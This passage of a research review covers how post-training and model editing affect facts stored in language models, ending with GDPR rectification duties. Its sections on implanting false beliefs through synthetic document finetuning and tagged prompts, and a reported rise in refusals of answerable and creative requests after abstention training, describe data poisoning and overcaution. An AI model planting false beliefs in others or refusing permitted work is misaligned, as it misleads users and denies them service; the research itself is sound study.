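Zhou and colleagues made a broader claim in *LIMA*, also published in 2023. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, while alignment, here meaning turning it into an assistant, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a model on 1,000 prompts with answers in one consistent style, and it followed instructions well.

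If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, post-training already changes mostly how a model expresses what it knows. But the hypothesis is vaguely worded, and critics have pointed to tasks on which models keep improving through a lot of post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hypothesis with something measurable, the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. This length includes everything the adaptation adds, whether training examples, new parameters or a prompt.

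Programs of only 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks tested, which covered maths, translation and following instructions. Models with only pre-training could also score well, but sometimes needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores. After post-training, far shorter programs could achieve the same performance.

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, so 151 kilobytes can't account for much of what the model does. But 151 kilobytes can hold roughly 25,000 words of plain text, enough for a few thousand one-line facts, and none of the three tasks measures factual recall. The result therefore supports the hypothesis for abilities but doesn't show whether it holds for facts.

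In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for where Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B store facts, before and after post-training. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and had it reply "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then replaced its internal state at one word and one layer with the state from "The city of Paris is in France". If the swap pushed the reply towards "TRUE", the state at that word and layer carried the fact.

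Fine-tuning hardly changed these maps. For Llama, the correlation between the maps before and after was about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones also stayed nearly the same. When used to judge the assistant's internal states, a probe fitted to the base model and one fitted to the assistant differed in accuracy by less than 4 percentage points.

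Refusal of harmful requests was different. When the researchers added the assistant's own "refusal direction" to its activations, it refused every harmless request they tried, compared with 8% when they added the base model's. Post-training seems to affect when a model refuses far more than where it stores facts.

However, fine-tuning could change a fact without changing where the model stores it, for example by replacing a correct capital with a wrong one. Du and colleagues also averaged over many statements, so a few damaged facts wouldn't show, and they tested whether models recognise facts rather than produce them. When they moved internal states between models, states from the base model worked in the assistant, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones, which is more than a change of format.

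### The first controlled measurements

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Schulman's prediction on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They first had to find out which facts it knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. This sorted the facts into four grades:

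| Grade | Most likely answer | Sampled answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
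| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learnt the unknown ones much more slowly. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had hardly learnt them. After 50 passes it had learnt everything, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple formula fitted the results well:

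accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learnt to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts. For a training set that is half known and half unknown facts, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learnt only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learnt both. On types of question that weren't in the training set, the effects of K and U were both less than half as large.

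Training only on "maybe known" facts gave an accuracy of 43.6%, against 40.5% for "highly known" ones, mainly because the model got better at other "maybe known" facts. Practice at retrieving half-remembered facts seems to help the model retrieve others, which fits the evidence that recall is a separate skill. A developer who removes everything the model is unsure of would therefore discard the most useful examples.

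These experiments confirmed that training on unknown facts lowers accuracy, but they did not show why. The model may have learnt to guess, as Schulman said, or it may have lost some of the facts it had.

### Why old facts disappear

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models, using 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. They also tracked facts that the model knew well but that were not used in fine-tuning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, accuracy on this third group reached 93% in the first pass or two, while the model was learning the question-and-answer format. It then fell to 78% as the model learnt the unknown facts. When the unknown facts were left out of fine-tuning, accuracy on the third group ended at 96%.

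They considered three explanations. The model might have learned to answer regardless of what it knows, which is Schulman's account. It might have run out of capacity, so that new facts replaced old ones. Or the new facts might have interfered with old ones that the model represents similarly.

In one experiment, researchers taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learnt both kinds perfectly. With a million invented places, its accuracy on real places that it had known fell by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic, but by at most 4 when they were random identifiers.

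That is hard to square with a shortage of room, since a million facts are a million facts whatever the places are called. It also counts against a general habit of guessing, because both versions gave the model the same practice at answering questions about places it had never heard of. Names between the two extremes had effects in between. These are the results for 10,000 invented places of each kind:

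| Invented name | Similarity to real cities inside the model, before training | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory in which every place has a score for every country. Teaching it where one place is changes the scores of other places in proportion to how similar their representations are. Suppose Milan scores 5 for Italy and 3 for Greece, and learning "Bergadena is in Greece" adds 3 to Bergadena's score for Greece. If the similarity between the two places is 0.7, Milan's score for Greece rises by 2.1, to 5.1, and the model puts Milan in Greece. If the similarity is 0.1, the score rises to only 3.3,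 and the model still puts Milan in Italy. In a real model, learning one fact changes other scores far less than this, but the changes from thousands of facts add up.

On this account, the model should lose the facts with the narrowest margins first, and it did. Accuracy fell by 21 points on "maybe known" facts, from 64% to 43%, and by 13 points on highly known ones.

However, the experiment addresses only part of Schulman's argument, because it measured what happened to facts the model already knew. Schulman was worried about what a model does when it lacks the answer. A model could keep every old fact and still have learnt to invent a country for any unfamiliar town. The identifiers also look so unlike place names that the model might apply any habit it learnt from them only to similar strings.

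### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If interference causes the damage, a developer can try to prevent it. Kaplan and colleagues found two ways.

The simpler one is to train only the attention layers, which teaches the model the format but hardly any new facts. Accuracy on the facts outside the training set then stayed at 93%. Training only the feed-forward layers, the other main component of the network, did as much damage as training everything. Within the feed-forward layers too, the parts that learnt more new facts lost more old ones. (In one appendix the researchers write that training all the attention parameters together doesn't protect old facts, but their own figures for the small model show that it does.)

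The other way, self-distillation, lets the model learn the new facts. The developer first trains the model on familiar facts for one pass, so that it knows the format, and keeps a frozen copy as a "teacher". Training then continues on familiar and unknown facts together, with a penalty for drifting away from the teacher's predictions. For an answer one word long, and leaving out a setting called temperature, the quantity that training reduces is:

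loss = −log q(answer) + λ × Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

Here q is the probability the model gives a word, and p is the probability the teacher gives it. The first part is the ordinary training loss, which shrinks as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. The second part, a sum over all possible words w, is zero when q and p match and grows as they diverge. The researchers set λ, the weight of this penalty, to 1.

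At that setting, the loss is lowest when q is halfway between the teacher's prediction and complete certainty in the new answer. If the teacher assigns almost no probability to Greece as Bergadena's country, the model ends up assigning it about 50%, enough to make it the top answer, and spreads the rest as the teacher did. Ordinary training would keep raising the probability towards 100%, with side effects on Milan throughout. The temperature the researchers used changes the exact figure, but the new answer still gets at least half.

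After self-distillation, accuracy on the old facts was 91%, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning, but the model learnt 93% of the new facts instead of 95%. Methods that limit changes to the weights, rather than to the predictions, did much worse: the best kept only 83% of the old facts. In Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Qwen 2.5, self-distillation stayed within 2 to 3 points of training on familiar facts alone, while ordinary fine-tuning was 11 to 12 points lower.

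Real fine-tuning data seldom looks like a list of capitals, so the researchers also tried 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts are scattered through all kinds of answers. They measured how often a judging model preferred each version's replies, and how many facts outside the training data it still got right:

| Training | Replies preferred | Facts right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
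| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score by only 2.5 points. The 15-point loss therefore overstates the harm of normal instruction data, because it came from training on data that was half unknown facts, repeated until the model had learnt them all.

### Whether developers still have a reason to leave facts alone

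Self-distillation removes much, but not all, of the practical reason for leaving stored facts alone. All three models in these experiments are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and none generates reasoning before answering. The facts covered only four relations, such as which country a place is in. A right answer to the trained question also doesn't show that a model has learned a new fact deeply.

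A loss of 2 points can also mean many forgotten facts. If a model reliably knew a million facts of this kind and lost 2% of them, it would forget 20,000 while learning 8,000. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the researchers attribute some of the remaining loss to learning the format, and interference mostly affects similar facts. But nobody has measured it for a leading model.

Leaving new facts out of the training data can also reduce accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the small model only on highly known facts, its accuracy on weakly known facts, which it has stored but rarely produces, fell from about 16% to between 4% and 5%. With unknown facts included, it stayed at about 14%. The researchers suggest that practising on easy facts makes harder ones less accessible. The training that best protects well-known facts can therefore further suppress the weakly known ones,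 which expression-only fixes are meant to bring out.

The forgotten facts may also still be in the weights. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference may disrupt a model's access to a fact without erasing it. If so, some of the measured forgetting is a recall failure that better prompts or thinking before answering could reverse.

Self-distillation has not been shown to fix the habit of guessing. A model that learns "Bergadena is in Greece" without forgetting that Milan is in Italy has still been trained to answer a question it had no basis for answering. Several groups have tried to avoid this by matching the training text to what the model already knows.

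### Training on what the model already believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares sources of training text for three models of about 7 billion parameters, which had to write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. One source was Wikipedia. The other was the model's own writing, broken into single claims. The researchers kept either the claims that Wikipedia supported or the claims that a probe of the model's activations classed as true. They then joined the surviving claims into new training texts, and put in a refusal where nothing survived. For biographies by Mistral 7B, the results were:

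| Training text | Claims that were right | Claims per biography | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own writing, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own writing, claims supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own writing, claims chosen by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The text chosen by the probe worked best in all nine combinations of model and subject, even though it contained more false claims than the text checked against Wikipedia. Its lead over the checked text ranged from almost nothing to 8 points, and its lead over Wikipedia itself was at least 12. In one case, training on accurate summaries reduced the accuracy of Llama 2's claims about plots from 47% to 26%. Schulman's argument predicts such a drop when a model has to imitate details it never learnt.

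Comparing the trained models with the untrained one makes every method look better than it is. Before training, Mistral made about 19 right claims and 44 wrong ones per biography. After the best training, it made about 8 right and 2 or 3 wrong, and refused to write nearly a third of the biographies. The researchers kept all the training texts short so that they could compare the methods fairly. This alone improved accuracy, since even training on random claims raised the share of right claims from 30% to 53%. It is fairer to compare the trained versions with each other, because they wrote biographies of similar length and refused about equally often.

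Calling the probe's choices the model's beliefs is also a stretch, because the probe was trained on labels from an outside fact-checking system for biographies of other people. It may have partly learnt which kinds of claim are safe to make.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, test the model's knowledge more directly. Their method, Recall Rewrite, starts from an ordinary set of human-written answers:

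1. A second model splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it.
4. The second model rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

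For Qwen 3 4B, about 79% of the factual claims passed. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, then asked both to write about 500 people. The evidence supported 36% of the first model's claims and 56% of the second's. The second model made fewer claims of both kinds. Supported claims fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561, and unsupported ones fell by nearly four-fifths, from about 9,000 to 2,000. On a broader set of 500 subjects, supported claims fell by about a quarter and unsupported ones by about half.

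The rewritten answers also made the model refuse 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4. Its score on a common measure that counts a refusal as perfectly accurate rose from 34% to 76%, mostly because of these refusals. Becker and colleagues warn against interpreting the increase as better factual writing. The model correctly refused more questions about invented things, but it also refused more questions that had answers. In a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

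One of their experiments comes closer to Schulman's argument than anything by Gekhman or Kaplan and their colleagues. They made three training sets with the same prompts, the same 1,777 answers' worth of tasks and the same 302 refusals, and varied only how many of the factual claims in the answers the model knew. The results for biographies were:

| Known claims in training | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Share supported |
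|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| None | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one whose training answers stayed within its knowledge went on to refuse often. When the answers included claims a model didn't know, the refusals no longer separated what it knew from what it didn't, and it learnt to answer nearly everything. The answers in the last set were somewhat shorter, and the experiment used one small model, but this is good evidence that unfamiliar training answers teach a model to guess. It also supports the idea that abstention training needs to start from what the particular model knows.

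When Becker and colleagues let the model write its own training answers but didn't check the claims, the result was no more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. Their full method requires many calls to a strong second model for every training answer, and they describe it as better suited to diagnosis than to preparing large training sets.

An alternative that takes fewer resources keeps the risky claims in the training text and makes the model less sure of them. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) starts from training answers in which each sentence has a score for how doubtful its facts are. Ordinary training reduces −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next word of the answer. On doubtful factual words, *PRISM* adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), weighted by the doubt score. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.7 when p is 50% and 2.3 when p is 90%, so it mainly affects overconfident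 predictions. It applies only where the word is already the model's first choice and would remain so after the change.

Average scores on three factual tests rose modestly, by 0.5 to 2.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B lost 3 points on MMLU, and stronger penalties tended to lower general ability in Qwen 3 4B. The factual tests gave the models documents to work from, so the higher scores show better use of evidence but little about recall.

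None of these methods corrects a false belief. If a model has stored the wrong birthplace for someone and gives it every time, Recall Rewrite classes the true birthplace as unknown, because the model's answers contradict it, and deletes it from the training text. Training on the model's own writing can strengthen a false belief, because the model is trained on any false claim that the probe accepts. The penalty in *PRISM* can make the model less confident in a wrong birthplace that appears in its training text, but the lost probability goes to other answers the model already rated as likely.

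## Adding and correcting stored facts

A model that has stored the wrong birthplace for someone can decline the question, hedge its answer or think for longer, but none of these will produce the right birthplace. The same is true if the model never learnt the fact, or if the fact has changed since developers collected the training text, as when a country elects a new president. Because training text ends on some date, every model will eventually hold outdated facts, however good its recall. Search can supply the correct fact for one conversation, but it doesn't change the weights.

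### Whether models still lack facts

How much developers can gain by adding facts depends on how many are missing. Yona and colleagues argue that most of the progress on factual questions came from encoding more facts in models, and little from models getting better at recognising what they don't know. On SimpleQA-Verified, most of the leading models they plot answer nearly every question and get many wrong. The few with lower error rates decline far more often and lose right answers by doing so.

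This supports the part of their claim about recognising gaps. The other part is harder to establish from such scores, because accuracy rises whether a model stores more facts or recalls more of the facts it already stores.

WikiProfile does separate the two, and it showed that the strongest models had already encoded nearly all the facts. This can be consistent with the account of Yona and colleagues because they are describing past gains, and the steep fall in encoding failures from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest fits that account. The tests also differ in how rare their facts are. Calderon and colleagues describe their Wikipedia facts as relatively prominent, while Yona and colleagues deliberately chose tests about very rare subjects, with questions such as which American TV station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*, a fact a model could lack even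 if it had encoded nearly all of Wikipedia.

Researchers could measure how quickly encoding falls off for facts outside Wikipedia, since an automated pipeline wrote WikiProfile's questions and profiling a leading model on them costs only about $500. For now, it seems reasonable to expect recall to be the main problem for prominent facts and storage to matter more for obscure ones. Developers will always need to add facts that change over time, which WikiProfile leaves out.

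### How model editing works

Retraining a model from scratch to correct a few facts would be absurdly expensive. Model editing instead changes a small part of the weights directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the most studied approach, which has three steps:

1. **Locate the fact.** Researchers look for the layers that most influence the answer, for example by altering internal states and watching the output. They usually pick early feed-forward layers. The first part of such a layer turns the subject of a sentence into a pattern of activity, the "key". The second part, a matrix of weights W, turns the key into a "value" that steers later layers towards an answer.
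2. **Find the new value.** For "The president of the United States is", the key comes from the word "States". An optimiser searches for the value that makes the new president's name most likely.
3. **Solve for the weight change.** The method looks for a change, Δ, that produces the new value for the new key while disturbing other facts as little as possible.

In MEMIT, a widely used method that can write thousands of facts at once, the third step minimises:

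λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ are the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ are those of existing knowledge. The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the error on existing knowledge. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term.

Suppose W has just two weights and one output. The new fact uses both inputs equally, and its output has to rise by 1. The old facts rely much more on the first input, so changing the two weights by a and b causes an error of 8a² + b² on them. If λ₁ is 8 and λ₂ is 1, the method minimises 8(a + b − 1)² + 8a² + b², which gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.8. The output for the new fact therefore rises by 0.9. The outputs for old facts change little on average, but the few that rely on the second input change much more. An old fact that uses only the first input shifts by 0.1, while one that uses only the second shifts by 0.8.

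Other methods balance new facts against existing ones differently. The earlier method ROME stores the new fact exactly, while the newer AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave the outputs for existing keys unchanged.

An edit that works on the original prompt can still fail on paraphrases. After 1,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, the best method that Liu and colleagues tested succeeded on 99% of the original prompts but only 54% of the paraphrases in CounterFact, a standard set of edits. On another set, ZsRE, the figures were 95% and 89%.

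These scores don't cover facts that follow from the edit. If someone edits a model to say that the capital of France is Lyon, the model should also change its answer about which river runs through the French capital. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which edits failed to spread to related facts.

### When the old fact comes back

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* calls an edit "superficial" when certain text before a question brings back the old answer, as it did with the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. In one example, a model edited to name a new US president did so when asked the question alone, but went back to answering Biden when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

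The study tried three kinds of opening text on Llama 3 8B. All the methods below gave the new answer every time without it. With it, they returned to the old answer this often:

| Editing method | Wikipedia summary of the old answer | Old answer's name repeated | Question naming the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

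The researchers built the test from cases in which the old answer had come back, so these failure rates don't apply to edits in general. Some of the effect may also arise because repeating a name makes a model more likely to produce it, whatever the model has stored. The comparison between methods is more informative. Edits made with AlphaEdit, which was designed to protect existing knowledge, were the most likely of the three to revert under two of the openings, yet all three methods would have scored perfectly on a test with plain prompts.

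The researchers found that certain attention heads in the later layers of the edited models still carried the old answer and brought it back into the prediction. Holmov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by trying to undo edits. They made thousands of edits with ROME and MEMIT, such as changing Marie Curie's discovery from radium to krypton, and used training to find a single list of weights to set to zero. The list covered 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer. On edits not used in training, zeroing these weights made the model prefer the original answer in 68–82% of cases, up from 7% or less.

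The list contained no facts about Curie or anyone else, so the original answers must still have been in the model. Holmov and colleagues think an edit works by adding a signal so strong that later layers attend to it instead of the old fact. When they kept the listed weights switched off during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This mechanism would also explain why related facts don't update, because the edit overrides one answer without changing the related facts stored in the model.

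The tests covered only ten types of fact and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and other editing methods may work differently. But the tests are good evidence that an edit can mask an error, so a developer who changes a model's weights to remove a false statement about someone can't assume the statement is gone.

### Testing how deeply a model holds a fact

Since a right answer to one question proves so little, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed three broader tests of what they call belief depth:

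- **General use:** whether the model applies the fact in tasks that don't mention it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether the model keeps to the fact under pressure. The researchers told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
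- **Internal representation:** whether a probe for true and false statements classifies the new fact as true.

They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Some were plausible events from after the model's training, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others were false versions of earlier events, or technical claims that only an expert would doubt, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The rest were blatantly false, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

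The researchers compared three ways of implanting facts. The simplest was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model wrote for each fact. The second was AlphaEdit. The third was synthetic document finetuning, in which a model writes tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted, and the target model trains on these documents and ordinary web text.

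| Method | General use | Robustness | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Succeeded, except on blatant falsehoods | Often gave way | Passed an ordinary probe, failed a stricter one |
| AlphaEdit | Failed | Failed | Did poorly |
| Synthetic documents | Succeeded, except on some blatant falsehoods | Mostly held, except on blatant falsehoods | Passed an ordinary probe, passed a stricter one only for the most plausible facts |

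For the stricter probe, the researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and searched for any single direction in its activations that separated true from false. The probe flagged most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training and three of the five about earlier events. A flag doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a fact, because the probe may have detected side effects of training. For instance, the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

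The ordinary probe also classified prompted facts as true, even though the model often abandoned them when challenged. A developer who relied on that probe alone would have thought the prompt had changed the model's beliefs.

AlphaEdit is designed to change single-sentence facts, but the researchers gave it a harder task, a story of several paragraphs that they had to break into sentences. It might do better at changing one name or date, although the evidence on superficial editing suggests that even successful edits of that kind can be shallow.

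Beliefs that models learned from synthetic documents were highly persistent. Giving a 32-billion-parameter model up to about 1,200 tokens to examine its beliefs made almost no difference to them. In debates, models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, citing supporting details from the documents. But the same model could accept a claim in one setting and reject it in another. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

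### From implanted falsehoods to real corrections

These experiments implant falsehoods, while a developer fixing errors wants to replace a falsehood with a truth. That may be easier, because a true fact agrees with most of what the model has learnt about related matters, and a false one often conflicts with it. In support of this, Slocum and colleagues found that a fact's plausibility strongly affected how well the model absorbed it. CounterFact also replaces true answers with false ones, so an edited model that reverts there is returning to a truth that the rest of its knowledge supports.

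But real errors can be entrenched too. Thousands of pages may support a common misconception that a model has learnt, and nearly everything written before a fact changed gives the old version. Real news can also be more surprising than these falsehoods were. For events after the model's training, the researchers took striking real ones, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and trained the model on versions in which they had not happened. That is probably easier than teaching a model that a government fell.

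It is also unclear when a model with implanted beliefs holds those beliefs and when it is playing along. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an implanted belief, like any other belief researchers attribute to a model, may be role-play or may depend on context. This matters less to a developer who only wants right answers, as long as the model gives them in every setting that users will meet.

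The method has side effects. Slocum and colleagues mixed in web text and put a special tag before each synthetic document, because otherwise the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that Qwen3-8B models trained on documents about one false fact got worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on maths and general knowledge held up. If a correction makes a model worse at recognising that Hogwarts is fictional, it could cause more errors than it removes.

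Their alternative is a compromise between training and prompting. They trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating its fact, so that the model would learn to treat whatever is in the tag as its own knowledge. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The original model answered as if the false fact were true, without citing the prompt, 9% of the time. After training on 10,000 facts, it did so 86% of the time.

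A developer could in principle update such a model by editing a list. However, the model abandoned facts under pressure more often than models trained on each fact separately, and it would accept a false entry as readily as a true one. Sutradhar and Roger see the method as a research tool and don't recommend it for deployed models.

Developers also have to word corrections carefully. *Negation neglect*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes models failing to learn negations in training. Documents saying that The Stone Roses did *not* play their first gig at the Boardwalk might therefore strengthen the wrong link between that band and the venue. It is probably safer to write that Oasis played their first gig there.

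### Learning facts one after another

A model in use needs new facts all the time, so each correction has to persist through later ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, updating the weights after each. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. The test questions included whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

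The model learned each fact either from one statement repeated in two formats or from 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. Right after learning a fact from repetition, the model often stated it but failed to answer the question. Its accuracy was 26–28 percentage points higher when graders accepted any answer that included the fact than when they required the right conclusion. With varied examples, the gap was only 3–4 points.

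The difference grew as the model learnt more facts. After the twentieth fact, a model that had learnt everything by repetition answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for a model that had learnt from varied examples. For a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

Surprisingly, how the model had learnt the old fact hardly mattered. In another experiment, it learnt one fact and then ten more, with these results for the first:

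| How it learnt the first fact | Ten later facts by repetition | Ten later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

So a developer can't protect a correction just by teaching it well, because everyone who later updates the model also has to take care. Repetition also changed the weights more than varied examples did, and O'Neill and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the difference.

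Among facts learnt by repetition that the model could no longer use at all, the statement of a typical fact still kept 69% of the probability it had gained in training. About two-thirds of the model's wrong answers to questions about these facts mentioned something it had learnt later. This looks like a failure of recall, and like the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found in fine-tuning, but O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that the facts could be recovered.

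Even with varied examples, the model's average score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly maths and general knowledge, fell from 81% to 62% after it was taught twenty facts. The model was small and most of the facts contradicted what it had learnt before, so ordinary updates may do less harm, but nobody could maintain a commercial assistant with losses this large.

### Damage from many edits

Model editing changes fewer weights for each fact, but the changes accumulate. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B lost the edits and much of its general ability to understand language after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, with both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. When the researchers made the same edits in a single batch, the model still worked after 10,000.

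They traced the difference to how each method handles earlier edits. MEMIT ignores them, and in the worst case its weights grow in proportion to the number of edits. A method that protects earlier edits slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Liu and colleagues instead keep a running total of all the edits and calculate each update so that, under certain conditions, the result matches solving for all of them together. After 10,000 edits with this method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer to 91% of CounterFact prompts, though its success rate on paraphrases was only 49%. Its MMLU score was 70.5%, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits.

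*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the breakdown. A model's general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant directions in its weight matrices, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Protecting those directions preserved much of the models' ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

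Rival groups agree that older editors fail, but the number of edits they survive varies with the test:

- *HiEdit* (2026) reports a sharp decline in most general skills after 5,000 edits with existing methods. Its own method stayed close to the unedited model on most tasks after 10,000.
- *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100 and found that the damage from older methods extended to maths and coding.
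- In *ManiEdit* (2026), where each edit was a longer passage of text, two existing methods fell to almost zero on three language tests after just 100 edits. The new method held up for all 500.

That agreement is better evidence than the figures any group reports for its own replacement method. The newer methods do seem to let models of around 8 billion parameters keep working after thousands of edits. But a model that can still do maths after 10,000 edits may have learned all of them only superficially. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that the usual aims of editing don't ensure that a model can apply an edited fact more widely.

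Another option is to store editable facts separately from the weights that do everything else. *EngramEdit* (2026) works on models with a separate memory that stores entries for short sequences of words. It changes only selected entries and penalises large changes to those that many other texts use. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. This method requires developers to build the memory into the model from the start, so it can't help with assistants that store facts and skills in the same weights.

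## Blocking or correcting false statements about people under data protection law

A developer may have a legal duty to correct a model's false statement about a living person in Europe, even though no method of rewriting stored facts is fully reliable. The duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which applies in the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

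### Accuracy and the right to rectification

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Whether data count as inaccurate depends on what the controller uses them for. Article 16 gives individuals the right to have a controller rectify inaccurate data about them "without undue delay" and complete incomplete data, for example by adding a statement.

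Article 5 allows a controller to either erase or correct a wrong date of birth, and Article 16 allows the person to ask for the right one. Neither article mentions keeping the wrong date but hiding it from people.

These duties have limits. Article 5 requires only reasonable steps, and the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to rectification* notes that Irish law balances the right against freedom of expression and information.

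The link to purpose could also help OpenAI. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, set up a task force on ChatGPT. In its May 2024 report, the task force accepted that OpenAI processes the data to train a model, not to provide accurate information, according to the law firm William Fry's summary, *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. A wrong birthday hardly matters for that purpose. But the task force worried that users would take the output as fact. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes its view that OpenAI's transparency measures help to prevent misunderstanding but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". A general warning, like a hedge on every answer, doesn't help readers identify which statements to doubt.

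### The complaint about a date of birth

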